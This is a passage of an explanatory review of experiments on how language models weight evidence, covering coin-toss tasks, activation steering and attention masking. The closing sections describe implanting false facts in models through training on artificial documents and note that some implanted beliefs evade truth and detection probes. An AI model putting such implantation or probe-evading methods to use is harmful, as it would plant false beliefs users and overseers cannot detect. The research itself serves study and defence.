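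Most of these errors disappeared when models reasoned in writing before answering. Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B then weighted 64 tosses as 58 to 67 tosses, whether they were given a record or a summary, and weighted 16 tosses as 15 or 16. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total.

The models' answers depended on the counts they wrote down. When Qwen3.8-27B miscounted a record in a way that changed the answer, its reply matched the wrong count in 179 of 183 cases. Because the models wrote out the amount of evidence, these results do not show that their hidden states had already kept it separate from the direction of belief. When the models were told a rate instead, they had no count to write down, and after reasoning they gave the rate only as much weight as 3 to 9 tosses.

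Li and colleagues also tested three proprietary models by asking them to reply with just a number. The table gives the weight of 64 tosses for these models and for two open models tested in the same format.

| Model | Record, expected count | Summary, expected count | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 45 | 57 | 30 | 23 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18 | 103 | 16 | 44 |
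| GPT-6 Sol | 67 | 49 | 72 | 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59 | 59 | 58 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |

Claude's accuracy may come from its reasoning, which cannot be switched off. It used reasoning tokens on 98 percent of the prompts. Gemini used them on only 5 percent and was also accurate, which suggests that a model can give a record and a summary nearly the correct weight without writing out the counts. But outside researchers cannot inspect Gemini's hidden states or rule out computation that the service does not report. Since both models did well, the open models' failure to improve with size is not a general limit on language models.

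### Steering the answer and the weight

Li and colleagues also tried to change a belief's direction and weight one at a time, starting with direction. They averaged the hidden states separately for records with 75 percent heads and records with 25 percent heads, and used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector. They added or subtracted this vector once at the last 4 or 16 positions of a sixteen-toss record, then appended either sixteen new tosses or a neutral passage about a town library.

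The table shows how much of the resulting difference in continuations remained. For comparison, it includes the difference between real records with 75 and 25 percent heads. An ideal observer would keep 53 percent of that difference after sixteen new tosses. The ranges cover different layers and numbers of positions.

| Model | Steered, after 16 tosses | Real record, after 16 tosses | Steered, after neutral text | Real record, after neutral text |
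|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5% to 12% | 42% | 156% to 166% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% to 24% | 43% | 100% to 107% | 87% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 34% to 61% | 29% | 59% to 60% | 80% |

In Llama and Qwen3-8B, steering initially changed the prediction at least about as much as a real record did. Sixteen new tosses removed most of the effect, but neutral text of the same length did not, so the loss came from the new evidence rather than the added distance alone. The steered belief had the right direction but carried much less weight against new evidence than a belief formed from a real record.

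In Qwen3.8-27B, the steered belief persisted at least as well as a real one. This is a hybrid model in which three of every four layers replace attention to earlier positions with a running state that changes with each token. One of the weaker edits initially produced only 31 percent of the natural difference. It kept 61 percent of that effect after the new tosses and 60 percent after the neutral library passage, so the new evidence weakened it no more than the neutral text did.

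Li and colleagues then tried to change the weight by adding the average difference between records of 64 and 8 tosses to the short records. In Llama, the short record's weight stayed between 3 and 5 tosses, compared with 17 for the long record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it stayed between 2 and 3, compared with 21.

Copying hidden states from the last one or four positions of a 64-toss record into an 8-toss record did no better. The 8-toss record's weight stayed at about 2 in Qwen3.8-27B, the same as with a control procedure. In Llama it was about 6, compared with 6.5 for the control.

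These results are failures of the fourth test for separateness, which requires the model to use both quantities when it produces its output. They do not rule out a usable representation of the amount of evidence, because the interventions could have missed it. Sarfati and colleagues found that the mean and spread of a list of numbers lie along curves, and a straight-line edit can miss a curved representation. Transplanting only a few final positions would also miss a total that is distributed across the whole record.

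An edit to hidden states can carry forward into later steps. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), experimenters trained 7-billion-parameter models to write out the successive states of a system with known rules. When they changed the internal representation of one written state but not the visible text, the models applied the next rule to the edited state. The training required these models to compute each state from the one before, whereas in the coin task the original tosses were still in the prompt and a model could go back to them.

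### Steering as a change of starting belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied steering whose effect does not wear off. They showed chat models up to 128 example answers from a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how often the model's next answer matched it. They also steered the hidden states towards or away from the persona. With N examples, their formula is

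log-odds of the persona = starting log-odds + steering shift + g × N^(1 − α)

where g and α are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. Steering adds the same amount whatever the examples are, and each further example adds a little less than the one before. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit.

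In an invented example, the starting log-odds are −6, g is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples to reach even odds. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, it needs only 16. From even odds, 16 more examples raise the probability to 0.77 without steering and 0.84 with it. The steered model held its belief less firmly at even odds because that belief rested on fewer examples.

In this formula, steering changes the direction of belief without adding to the amount of evidence, which agrees with the results for Llama and Qwen3-8B in the coin task. The steering shift lasts here because, as Li and colleagues point out, the vector keeps acting while the model reads the examples. When they applied their own vector continuously in Llama, it also shifted the log-odds by a constant amount that new tosses did not remove, although it weakened the model's response to those tosses.

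Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to average behaviour in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The fit describes how answers change, so it does not show that the models store N.

### Do models keep a count or re-read the text?

Li and colleagues propose that these models make a new estimate from the text they attend to each time they answer, rather than keeping a count of the evidence behind a belief. Attention can recover a rough total of the evidence this way, as the constructed example with a start token showed.

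This would explain why the effect of a single steering edit fades. The edit changes the current answer, but the model later attends to the prompt again, which contains no tosses that support the edited answer. It would also explain why the layout and the wording of the question affect the weight, since both can change what the model attends to. When the model has written the totals into its own text, attending to earlier text gives the right answer.

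Li and colleagues tested the idea by hiding part of a record. Llama processed 64 tosses as usual, but an attention mask then prevented all later positions from attending to the earliest ones. Without the mask, these records had a weight of 14.4 tosses. Hiding the first 16 made almost no difference (15.3), but hiding 32 reduced the weight to 10.6, and hiding 48 reduced it to 4.2.

After 48 tosses were hidden, the last 16 were still visible, and the model had computed their hidden states with access to the whole record. If those states had contained a running total that the model used, the weight should have persisted. It fell to 29 percent of its original value, which is good evidence that Llama's continuation depends on access to the individual tosses. However, the influence of the record's direction also fell, to 34 percent, so the experiment does not show whether Llama represents direction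 and amount separately.

The explanation is harder to apply to the hybrid model, Qwen3.8-27B. Its recurrent state can carry a summary forward, which may be why it kept the steered belief. Its records also gained weight roughly in proportion to their length, though each had only about a third of the weight it should have had. Copying a few final positions would not transfer a recurrent state built up over 64 tosses, so the failed transplant is only weak evidence that the state lacks a count.

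The architecture may not be the reason, because Qwen3.8-27B is also newer than the other models Li and colleagues steered. No attention-only model of similar size had continuations suitable for the same experiment. Among the three largest models, the two hybrids weighted evidence no more accurately than the attention-only one.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) provides more direct evidence about stored counts. It studied counting in six open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. A linear probe could read the running count from the last token of the prompt at every depth tested, but changing the hidden state along the probe's direction almost never changed the answer. In the models that responded to interventions, information about the count built up across the items' positions, and the models used it about halfway through the network.

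The claim that language models in general keep no count is therefore too strong. These models had count information in their hidden states, but the information that was easiest to read at the end did not determine the answer. This also suggests why transplanting final positions might fail. The coin experiments support a narrower conclusion, that these open models do not draw on one stable total when they answer directly.

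Tests of advance predictions support the general idea more than its details. Before running the three larger local models, Li and colleagues wrote down seven predictions based on the smaller ones. The predictions about what affects the weight, such as the question, held in five of six cases, but those about the form of the effect held in only three of the eight cases the team could evaluate.

The coin task has an exact right answer and evidence that is easy to count, but all of that evidence is in the prompt. A model can't re-read its training text, so if it holds some beliefs from training more firmly than others, the difference must come from its parameters.

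### How firmly models hold implanted facts

Researchers can test how firmly a model holds a belief by teaching it something false and then challenging it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, direct edits to the parameters, and further training on 40,000 artificial documents that treated the fact as true.

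The prompt and the documents both led the model to use the false fact in ordinary tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. The direct edits mostly did not. But when another language model argued against the fact over four turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the model trained on the documents usually defended it. The trained model was less reliable on claims that contradict basic science, such as a false law of gravity. Longer reasoning made little difference to trained beliefs in a second model, Qwen3-32B.

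A standard truth probe did not detect this difference. For most kinds of fact, it classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false after either prompting or training. The model's belief had the same direction in both cases but was much firmer in one, so a reading along a truth direction does not reliably predict whether a belief will survive a challenge. Probes trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods could still detect most of them, but failed on the most plausible facts implanted with documents.

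The 40,000 documents supplied both more evidence and supporting details that the model could use in an argument, so the amount of evidence alone may not explain why the trained beliefs were firm. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents made the false fact carry over to new tasks much better than paraphrases of one description did. That fits the distinction between independent reports and copies of one story, although variety also gives a model practice in using the fact in different settings.

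For a cleaner comparison, Li and colleagues suggest training one copy of a model on individual observations and another directly on the target probability until both give the same prediction, then showing both the same contrary evidence. Nobody has yet reported this comparison. If the copy trained on observations changed its prediction less, that would be good evidence that parameters can store the weight of a belief as well as its direction.

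Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested whether a model can be made to believe a false fact without being trained on that fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on artificial documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put a new false fact in the tag. On simple questions, the original model acted on the new fact without citing the prompt in 9 percent of replies, compared with 86 percent after training on 10,000 other facts.

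One test for hidden disbelief used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a hidden state disposes a model to produce. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were about as rare in a model that had a fact only in its prompt as in a model trained on documents about that fact. But the model with the fact only in its prompt backed down more often when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed.
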